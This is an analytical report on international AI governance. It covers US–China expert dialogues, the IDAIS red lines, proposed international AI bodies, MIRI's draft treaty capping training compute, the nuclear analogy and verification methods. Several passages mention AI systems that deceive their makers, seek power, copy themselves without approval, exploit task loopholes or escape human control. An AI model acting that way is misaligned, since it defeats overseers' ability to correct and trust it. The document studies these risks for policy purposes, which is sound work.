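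Chinese experts rarely attack their government's policy in public, so their writing may show less disagreement than exists. They can still be useful intermediaries, because an American who wants to know whether Beijing might accept a particular rule will learn more from someone officials listen to than from an independent critic they ignore.

### Nuclear institutions that study AI

Arms control institutes have begun working on AI mostly by studying its use in the weapons they already covered. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) examines what happens when states put AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. SIPRI's researchers found that states still lack clear, shared definitions of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control".

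The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes the president's exercise of authority over nuclear forces from the wider system, including the communications that support it. Discussions of this subject often conflate the two. An AI tool that schedules maintenance on a radio network raises different questions from one that advises the president during an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, wants enforceable legal restrictions on military AI and does not think the Pentagon or the technology industry should set the limits alone.

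This work is valuable, but it would not affect most frontier AI. Even if every nuclear power removed AI from its command systems, a company could still train a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University hosted a research sprint, a short project in which participants used the history of arms control to study AI governance. Josephine Schwab asked whether nuclear agreements share a design that sets them apart from agreements on other weapons, and whether that design could work for AI. She looked at trigger mechanisms, the provisions that start an agreement's procedures when a particular event occurs. She selected agreements from the centre's collection that dated from 1963 or later, covered nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and had at least one of the United States, Russia and China as a signatory.

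That choice makes sense for learning how the great powers negotiate, but the sample can't show whether smaller states would design something better. One sprint is also much less than a permanent programme. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has gone further in one area. Its AIxBio Global Forum brings specialists together to reduce the risk that AI helps someone cause a biological catastrophe.

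Surprisingly few specialists in safeguards and treaty verification work full time on frontier AI, given how often politicians invoke the IAEA. This may be partly because their own field is in trouble. The leading experts on counting warheads have spent 2026 trying to save what was left of New START and the NPT review.

### How the Brookings dialogue works

The longest-running American–Chinese dialogue on AI began at a conference in Beijing in July 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The first meeting followed that October. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, recalls in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the founders worried about an arms race between two governments that barely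 talked to each other about AI. They started with two countries because, in his view, norms against nuclear proliferation had also begun with the superpowers and then spread.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The participants met in neutral countries, or by video during the pandemic. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the funders as the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest.

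Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under President Biden, led the American delegation. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels on the Chinese team, along with academics in military law, computing and international relations. It adds that "a few important team members" preferred not to be named. Former officers know how their armed forces make decisions and can call serving colleagues, but nothing they say in the dialogue commits their government.

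The participants soon found they were using the same words for different things, so they spent much of their time on a glossary. By February 2024 they were discussing six terms, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Each side set out what its own government's documents meant by each term, and the teams compared the results instead of negotiating a compromise definition. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared that August, and the teams had added ten more terms by January 2026. A second working group runs through military scenarios to find points where an AI system could cause a crisis.

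This work is slow, but it is meant to prevent disputes over what a promise means. If both governments promised "human control" of a weapon, one might mean that an officer approves each target, and the other that an officer switched the system on that morning. Each could then accuse the other of cheating while believing that it had kept its own promise.

The two teams agreed that weapons that use AI should comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and should operate under appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it. Brookings published this last principle in the spring of 2024. That November, Biden and Xi also said that humans must control the decision, and Kahl later described their statement as endorsing a principle from the dialogue.

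The order of events supports him but does not prove that the dialogue caused the statement. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop", and had joined Britain and France in a similar commitment that year. If the dialogue contributed, it more likely did so on the Chinese side, where it could show officials that the idea was not an American trick. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, made a more modest claim. She thought the meetings had built understanding and trust among the experts, but said tension between the two countries had limited the meetings' progress.

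The official talks also followed the unofficial ones. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to create a government dialogue on AI, four years after the experts first met. According to Xiao and colleagues, Trump and Xi agreed to restart such a dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

### The September 2026 proposals

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which two participants in the dialogue propose ways to prevent an AI incident from starting a war. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each contributed a national perspective, so the text is not a joint framework that the two delegations negotiated and adopted. Members of both delegations, including Sisson, had also contributed national perspectives to an earlier collection, *Steps toward AI governance in the military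 domain*.

Their views do overlap a good deal. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters story, describes what each of them wanted:

| | Sisson | Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear systems | Only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems | AI may not decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems |
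| Civilian infrastructure | The same rule for strategically important infrastructure | Protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare |
| Further steps | | A shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents |

A rule that a human must start an attack would reduce the danger that a faulty program starts a war by itself, but it would not stop a general from ordering the same strike deliberately. Neither expert proposed a limit on training frontier models, so even if their proposals were fully accepted, most of the risks that people compare with nuclear war would be unchanged.

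Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported them. At the September summit, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents, which sounds like Jiang's hotline. But before the summit, American officials had also proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of such incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The two ideas may have developed in parallel. Track II participants often know what officials are considering, and officials can test an idea through an expert before proposing it themselves.

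Chinese officials may not answer a hotline in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has pointed out that they refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She thinks they would wait for their leaders to agree on a response, which could take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over by then. A hotline for AI incidents would therefore need officials on both sides who are allowed to say immediately that an incident was not deliberate, but China's system gives very few people that permission.

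Jiang's request for a definition looks even more important after the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which did not define human involvement. The experts had spent years working on this problem.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) deal more directly with frontier AI. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started them in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Most participants are scientists, but governance specialists such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins also take part. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues. It began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and later became an independent non-profit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

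The format is almost the opposite of the Brookings one. Participants meet for about three days, write a short statement, sign it and publish it. Politicians can see from the scientists' signatures that people who understand the technology on both sides of the Pacific share a concern. But a public position is harder to retract, so this format is better for issuing broad warnings than for exploring concessions.

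| Meeting | Main result |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Call for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, 2024 | Proposals for emergency preparedness, proof of safety and research on verification |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Further support for red lines, and for research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Call for states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

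The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* contains the first statement. Its signatories warned that AI might help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and might later escape human control. They placed the main responsibility on the leading AI nations but did not say what form international coordination should take.

The Beijing statement was more specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* said that unsafe AI might threaten humanity "within our lifetimes". Its red lines cover systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. Some of these are easier to test than others. An evaluator can check whether a model copies itself to another machine in a contained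 network, but "seeking power" needs a much clearer definition before anyone can say that a model has done it.

In Venice, the participants turned to enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* treats safety as something that benefits every country, whoever pays for it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes an arrangement in which developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines, and an international body would help those governments coordinate.

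The 2026 London declaration focused on nearer dangers. Its signatories warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They expected biological risks to follow soon after, and saw the cyber problem as a warning about loss of control. This looks like a good subject for American and Chinese scientists to choose, because neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have such abilities, and the two can cooperate against them without first agreeing to limit each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar common interest when they negotiated the NPT.

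It is difficult to judge whether IDAIS has changed official policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits Track II statements, including two from IDAIS, with informing later official negotiations. But this assessment is not fully independent, because the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists the report among its publications and co-hosted the London dialogue in 2026.

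The red lines also came out two months before companies promised in Seoul to define intolerable risks. Those promises resemble the scientists' request, but each company chose its own limits rather than committing to the ones the scientists had named. The September 2026 call for control echoes the scientists' interest in an international institution, though people had been publicly proposing one since 2023. No government has made the IDAIS red lines binding law.

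The clearest official connection is through individuals who also work on government-backed projects. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a government-hosted document on how to make AI systems safe. So do Tse of Concordia AI, Max Tegmark of FLI and Meserole, who now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. These overlapping roles help their ideas reach governments easily, but a minister who hears the same advice from four bodies may be hearing it from the same few people.

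### Which nuclear roles does the AI field fill?

| Type of work | Who does it for frontier AI | State |
|---|---|---|
| Designing agreements and institutions | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, GovAI, Institute for Law and AI, Carnegie | Filled |
| Public campaigning | ControlAI, FLI, The Future Society | Filled |
| Unofficial US–China talks | IDAIS; Brookings and Tsinghua, mainly on military AI | Filled |
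| Drafting and testing treaty text | MIRI's Technical Governance Team | Thin |
| Technical advice to negotiators | AI safety institutes, RAND | Thin |
| Official negotiators | A few diplomats, most with other duties | Thin |
| Inspecting on behalf of member states | Nobody | Empty |

"Filled" means that several capable organisations do the work, whether or not they have succeeded. ICAN, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, helped bring about a treaty banning them in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could similarly win over most governments but fail to persuade the United States and China.

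One team with a strong position of its own does most of the detailed treaty drafting. A government that wanted a more modest agreement, such as compulsory incident reporting with a right to ask questions, would therefore find many papers that recommend it but few draft articles to give its lawyers.

The shortage of technical advisers is more serious than a list of institutes suggests. AI negotiators have no equivalent of the government weapons laboratories that advise on nuclear arms control, because the people who know how to hide a large training run or disguise what a model can do mostly work for the companies that rules would restrict. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited some experts, but it tests models and has no treaty delegation to advise.

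Responsibility for AI negotiations is clearer in China than in the United States. The Straits Times reports that China's foreign ministry assigns AI to the department that handles nuclear weapons and missiles, while Washington divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Putting AI in an arms control department lets the same officials build up experience from one meeting to the next, as Kennedy's arms control agency allowed Americans to do after 1961, though it does not make a government more willing to accept limits.

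Chinese and American AI experts also lack shared experiments like the seismic trials that prepared the way for the nuclear test ban. So far they have exchanged definitions, scenarios and signed warnings. A joint trial at a real data centre, even a small civilian one, would provide information that neither government could get from another statement.

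## What institutions have been proposed, and do nuclear models fit AI?

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" have many designs to choose from. In *International AI Institutions*, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos of the Institute for Law and AI reviewed 49 proposals for new international bodies. They grouped the proposals by function because bodies with the same name can do very different things. For example, two teams have each proposed an International AI Organisation. One would be a forum where governments discuss policy and write non-binding standards, while the other could lead its members to stop trading with a country.

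| Function | Usual precedent | A proposal for AI | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | The UN's climate science panel (IPCC) | An expert panel that tracks and forecasts AI progress | Research on AI risks is thin, and companies hold much of the data |
| Build political consensus | G20, OECD | A coalition that promotes democratic norms for new technology | A promise that many states can accept may be vague |
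| Coordinate national rules | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A body that certifies countries' AI regulation | Standards may take too long to write |
| Enforce limits | IAEA | An agency that inspects data centres | States may refuse such close oversight |
| Handle emergencies | Financial Stability Board | A board of national regulators that guards against AI shocks | Help may come too late |
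| Do research together | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A shared AI laboratory | Its models may leak |
| Share benefits | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | A partnership that supplies advanced AI | Dangerous abilities may spread too |

Proposals for enforcement are especially common, but no international body enforces limits on frontier AI today. Governments have begun to build consensus through the UN's scientific panel, the OECD and the AI summits.

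Maas and Villalobos do not favour one model over the others. They warn that people who model new institutions on organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much diplomacy has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing institutions instead of creating new ones, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. One organisation can also have several functions, as the IAEA does.

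### Four bodies for different jobs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and his colleagues, outlines four bodies, only one of which resembles the IAEA. They could be new or grow out of existing organisations.

Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring together experts from many countries to assess what advanced AI can do and how to manage it. It would not prohibit anything, so it would have no violations to punish. They worried that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to draw on, whereas a recent IPCC assessment, written by 234 scientists from 66 countries, drew on 14,000 papers. They also feared that governments would politicise its work. The UN panel created two years later does much of what they proposed and faces both problems.

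An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help national regulators adopt them, and perhaps check that states comply. The lightest check would have states report on themselves. A stricter one would audit national regulators, and the strictest would detect and inspect large data centres, roughly as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected governments to find it harder to agree on more intrusive checks.

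This organisation could not impose penalties itself, but its members could deny a state access to AI technology or computing power, or refuse to import its AI products. Ho and colleagues thought the organisation might struggle to keep up, since models that were at the frontier a year earlier are soon outdated and widely available. If a standard took three years to negotiate, anyone could already be able to download the systems it covered.

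The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop AI for countries that companies serve badly, much as Gavi negotiates bulk vaccine contracts. States could earn access by accepting safety rules, which would give them a reason to join the Governance Organization. But AI capable enough to persuade states to join may also be dangerous if misused. Ho and colleagues suggested that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI in "non-peaceful ways", presumably including some that the rules most need to cover. Access alone also would not help a country much if it lacked the infrastructure and trained people to use the technology.

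The last body, an AI Safety Project, would be a joint research laboratory, and belongs with the other proposals modelled on CERN.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, based their plan mainly on the international regulation of aviation, shipping and money laundering. States would agree on minimum standards, and each would write them into its own law and appoint a regulator. An International AI Organization would then audit each regulator, checking among other things whether it enforces the law, and certify the countries that pass.

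Members would penalise uncertified countries by restricting trade. They would ban imports of goods that contain AI from those countries, or that were made using such AI anywhere in the supply chain. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Aviation already works in a similar way. ICAO audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if its oversight falls short. Ports can detain ships from countries that fall behind on maritime standards. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

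The plan also deals with a common weakness of sanctions. A government that punishes a violator loses trade itself, so each government would rather leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring each state to write the trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. A government that refused to punish a violator would then risk losing its own certificate.

National regulators would deal with the companies, so OpenAI would not have to admit a Chinese inspector, and a Chinese laboratory would not have to admit an American one. This matters because some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. The organisation could still monitor companies directly at a government's request, which would help countries too small to build their own regulator.

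Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start the organisation and use access to their markets to draw in the rest. That would work well if the United States were among them. Without it, the founders would have to block goods containing American AI, which would hurt their own businesses first. Macron's suggestion of tying market access to the Paris Call carries the same risk on a smaller scale. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI system had helped design a car or write its software.

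The plan excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues thought that military arms control would be slower and harder, and that civilian rules could be a testing ground for it. But nuclear safeguards exist to catch states diverting civilian programmes to military use, and the plan doesn't cover this. A government with a certificate could move its most dangerous AI project into a defence ministry without breaking any rule.

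Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. None of the four AI summits held since then has produced such an agreement.

### A CERN for AI

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954 because none could easily afford the largest physics machines alone. People have used "a CERN for AI" to mean several different things.

Some want an open laboratory. LAION, a network that promotes open AI research, asked the United States and its allies for a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $3 billion, excluding the building, electricity and staff. Guterres hoped to raise roughly the same sum in initial pledges for his AI capacity fund.

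Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project has the narrower purpose of making AI reliable and harder to misuse. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models for this work. Ho and colleagues expected governments worried about AI risk, such as the American and British governments of the time, to start it with companies and non-profits, and other countries to join later.

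Neither version needs much enforcement, because neither restricts what anyone does outside the laboratory. If a member broke the security rules or stopped paying, the others could exclude it. The AI Safety Project could also fail if companies declined to share their models. It might reduce safety if it hired researchers away from companies where they could have fixed problems directly.

A third version would give the joint laboratory a monopoly. Maas and Villalobos describe Andrea Miotti's proposal for a Multilateral AGI Consortium, which would run the only advanced AI facility and share its discoveries once it had shown them to be safe. Everyone else would have to stop training systems above a set amount of compute. The proposal closely resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for nuclear energy. It would need the same inspectors and penalties as a ban, because others could otherwise break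 the monopoly in secret. Daniel Dewey, who proposed a similar monopoly, admitted that it might be politically impossible.

CERN's openness makes it a poor model for developing the most powerful AI systems. Its physicists can publish their findings because nobody can do much harm with them. A laboratory that built frontier AI would have to protect its models from thieves, and possibly from some of its own member states, so it might resemble the secret weapons laboratory at Los Alamos more than CERN.

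### MIRI's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) preceded MIRI's draft treaty. It borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to draft a moratorium on dangerous AI development, when few people had tried to write one.

MIRI's version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is far more detailed. Its treaty text defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that capability, so the agreement restricts the steps that lead to it, mainly by limiting how much compute developers use for training.

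| Compute used for training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |

No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same computing power, together outside a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about two years to reach the prohibited level. The limit on chips therefore supports the limit on training, but it gives much weaker protection in the middle band, which a small private cluster could enter in about a week.

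The agreement would set a low ceiling on training compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, only at ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training altogether. People could keep using existing models, but developers could give them only limited further training. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

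A limit on compute would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about an eightieth as much after four years, and the permitted 16 chips could train it in about nine days. The agreement therefore also restricts research that would make general AI systems more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but think that nothing narrower would work.

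The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. Nearly every other state would be encouraged to join. A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle band would have to show its code and data to a technical body, and could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had both approved in writing. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, needs a special arrangement because many governments do not recognise it as a state. According to the draft, IAEA inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

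The coalition would look for cheating by tracking chips, inspecting sites, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and its members would also use their own intelligence services. States that stayed outside would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A state that pursued superintelligence anyway would face sanctions, and if those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its project. The draft compares this to past interventions against weapons programmes, which suggests sabotage or even military force.

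Enforcement against the two leading members would be much harder. Bernard Baruch wanted a system in which no great power could veto its own punishment, but MIRI's draft requires the Executive Council to act by consensus, which gives every member a veto. The council also has to approve challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspicious site at another party's request. As written, this seems to let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. The other side could still rely on its own intelligence, and a refusal would itself be a warning. But the agreement would then depend on two rivals judging each other's behaviour, with no higher authority to settle disputes.

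### Is a ban justified?

The argument for a treaty banning superintelligence starts from how developers make modern AI. Instead of writing its behaviour line by line, they use a training process that automatically sets billions of numbers, and no one can reliably tell from those numbers how the system will act in a new situation. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent it. If a company built something far more capable than people before solving this problem, humanity might not get another chance to solve it.

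Scher and colleagues conclude that every country has to stop, since a disaster anywhere would affect everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They also want governments to act early, because nobody can predict how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and once one existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

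They rely heavily on the claim that many experts see roughly a 10% chance of human extinction, a risk no regulator would accept from a nuclear plant. The evidence for that number is rather weak. In the 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform people at everything, and the rest gave a lower figure or none. Two of the three sources for the general claim are a Wikipedia page and a collection of quotations from ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition.

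A 2% chance of extinction would also be alarming, so the case for a treaty depends on whether it would reduce the danger more than the alternatives, not on the exact figure. MIRI's draft takes as its starting point *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that the book argues much more fully that superintelligence would be disastrous than that a treaty is the best remedy and that states must adopt it now.

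Scher and colleagues try to fill the gap by answering people who prefer a less demanding plan. One such plan is a short pause in which AI systems do the research needed to make more powerful systems safe. Scher and colleagues reply that people would have to trust, or at least control, those early systems, which is still an unsolved problem. Another plan is to build better defences. They answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence, and that defenders may be too slow even where they could eventually win. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

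These are good reasons not to rely on any of the alternatives, but they are not evidence that a ban would hold for decades, and Scher and colleagues do not claim that it would. They accept that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence first and abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. Governments might also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think a private company in control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

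So a supporter of the ban has to believe that the danger is large, that nothing milder would contain it, and that two rival governments could sustain the agreement. Someone who accepts only the first claim could still support the early stages of MIRI's plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and would add tougher limits only as political support grew.

### What scholars learn from nuclear history

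MIRI's draft cites nuclear precedents throughout, as does much of the research on AI governance. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then followed their references. She included works that focused on AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear experience. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and arguments for extending existing law to particular military uses of AI.

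The works fall into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a new technology.** Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project describes how Soviet spies got past its security. He concludes that an AI project could not count on secrecy to give it a long lead in which to do its safety work at the end.
- **Security and strategy.** Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Another group's model of a technology race suggests that safety research can sometimes increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.
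- **International institutions.** Scholars discuss the IAEA more than most other models, but usually stress its limits. Many would combine parts of several organisations instead of copying one.
- **Safety rules within a country.** Researchers recommend borrowing from nuclear power regulation, for instance by requiring developers to show that certain risks are below a set level before they proceed. Others look at nuclear liability law and incident reporting.

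Hatz finds the last group the most optimistic. This makes sense, because a national regulator can copy a rule from nuclear power without needing a rival state to agree.

Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers established terms for discussing rivalry and examples of failed plans to learn from, and it makes radical ideas easier to take seriously because governments once considered similar ones. The Baruch Plan is an especially relevant failure. One study in the review concludes that Moscow rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If that is right, China has little reason to accept an AI agreement that would freeze an American lead. MIRI's draft at least applies the same ceiling to both countries.

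Hatz argues convincingly that nuclear history is worth studying, which is a fairly modest claim. Her review can't show how often the analogy leads to good policy, because researchers who concluded that nuclear history had nothing to teach probably wouldn't have written anything that qualified for inclusion.

### Where the analogy works and where it fails

The most obvious similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, the possibility of catastrophe, is the least helpful for designing an institution. Pandemics can also kill millions, yet the World Health Organization is very different from the IAEA. Rivalry between great powers is a more useful similarity. Each side fears that the other will cheat, so an agreement needs checks that both can trust, and nuclear negotiators have more experience designing these than almost anyone.

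The similarity between nuclear weapons and AI that matters most in practice, and is most disputed, is dependence on a scarce input that inspectors can monitor. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2025, argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. The writers accept that one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company. But they point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, expect Chinese companies to catch up, and note that better algorithms can partly replace better chips.

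They give two other reasons for rejecting the comparison. Nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of the bomb, whereas most uses of AI are commercial and have nothing to do with weapons. Also, even a crude bomb completely changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They accept that superintelligence might change this, but consider it an unproven idea.

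Supporters of compute controls reply that chips are AI's equivalent of fissile material. Software may be impossible to contain, but developers cannot train a frontier model without thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects from a short supply chain. In a study of nuclear verification included in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argues that if negotiators concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance, checking an AI agreement might become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved.

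The smuggling of chips past export controls does not show that safeguards would fail, because those chips were not subject to an international register or regular inspections. Nuclear controls have also failed at times, as India's use of a Canadian reactor showed. How much smuggling matters also depends on the limit being enforced. Breaking a limit set at the current frontier would take thousands of smuggled chips, but a few dozen could be enough to break MIRI's much lower one.

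The reply does not work for existing models. Anyone who gets hold of a trained model's weights can easily copy them, and running a model takes far less compute than training it. Governments might recover stolen plutonium, but not a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Hatz reports that leading supporters of compute controls accept this limit and also accept that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Controls on chips may therefore slow the development of new frontier models but do little to stop existing ones from spreading.

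Private ownership need not prevent international inspection of AI companies. Private companies own nuclear power stations in Japan, and IAEA inspectors check them because the Japanese government accepted safeguards and requires its companies to comply. The American government could do the same with OpenAI. The greater difficulty is that it would need AI companies' help to understand what it was inspecting.

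The breadth of AI's uses causes more trouble. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, so an inspector can tell ordinary fuel from weapons material. No similar gap separates an AI system that helps design medicines from one that helps design poisons. Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda, whom Maas and Villalobos cite among the critics, compared indiscriminate regulation of AI to "regulating the concept of nuclear fission itself". None of the four designs would regulate all AI, but any dividing line will forbid some harmless work and allow some dangerous work.

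The writers in AI Frontiers would rather improve existing institutions and learn from bodies such as ICAO and the US Food and Drug Administration. Trager and colleagues also took ICAO as a model, so a person can reject the nuclear analogy and still want an international body with real influence. The AI Frontiers approach seems to suit AI products already on the market better than nuclear non-proliferation does. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, and the worst AI accident might leave nobody able to learn from it.

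The lack of an agreed measure of danger may be the hardest difference to overcome. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and the physics behind that figure does not change. Compute is only a rough guide to what an AI system can do, and a threshold based on it quickly goes out of date. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and did not gain its broadest inspection powers until 1997. If an AI agency spent only four years negotiating a compute threshold, the threshold would need to be about 80 times lower when it took effect than when talks began, based on the estimate that MIRI's researchers use.

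## Could an international agreement on AI be verified?

Inspectors could check a simple AI agreement, such as a register of large data centres, with existing methods. They could not yet check with confidence what the chips inside those data centres are doing, because most of the equipment they would need exists only as designs or laboratory experiments. Researchers often use the IAEA as a starting point, which has to establish that a state's declarations are accurate and complete.

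### How nuclear safeguards work

A state that accepts full safeguards first declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and provides the designs of the facilities that handle it. Inspectors compare the designs with the buildings, sometimes during construction, when they can still look for hidden rooms or pipes.

The next step is accounting, in which each facility records what it receives, ships and holds, and the state reports the totals. Inspectors add receipts to the opening stock, subtract shipments and compare the result with what they find. The two figures should match exactly at a reactor, where fuel arrives in numbered assemblies. There is always a small discrepancy at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because some material sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error. If a plant separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and could measure it only to within 1%,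 80 kilograms could go missing before anyone was sure of a loss.

Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. Inspectors need to measure a container's contents again only if its seal is broken. Scher and colleagues cite a worldwide network of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

During an inspection, IAEA staff check the operator's records against the state's reports, count items, measure the radiation from some of them and send small samples to a laboratory. They choose the items at random, so a small team can check a large stock without the operator knowing where it will look.

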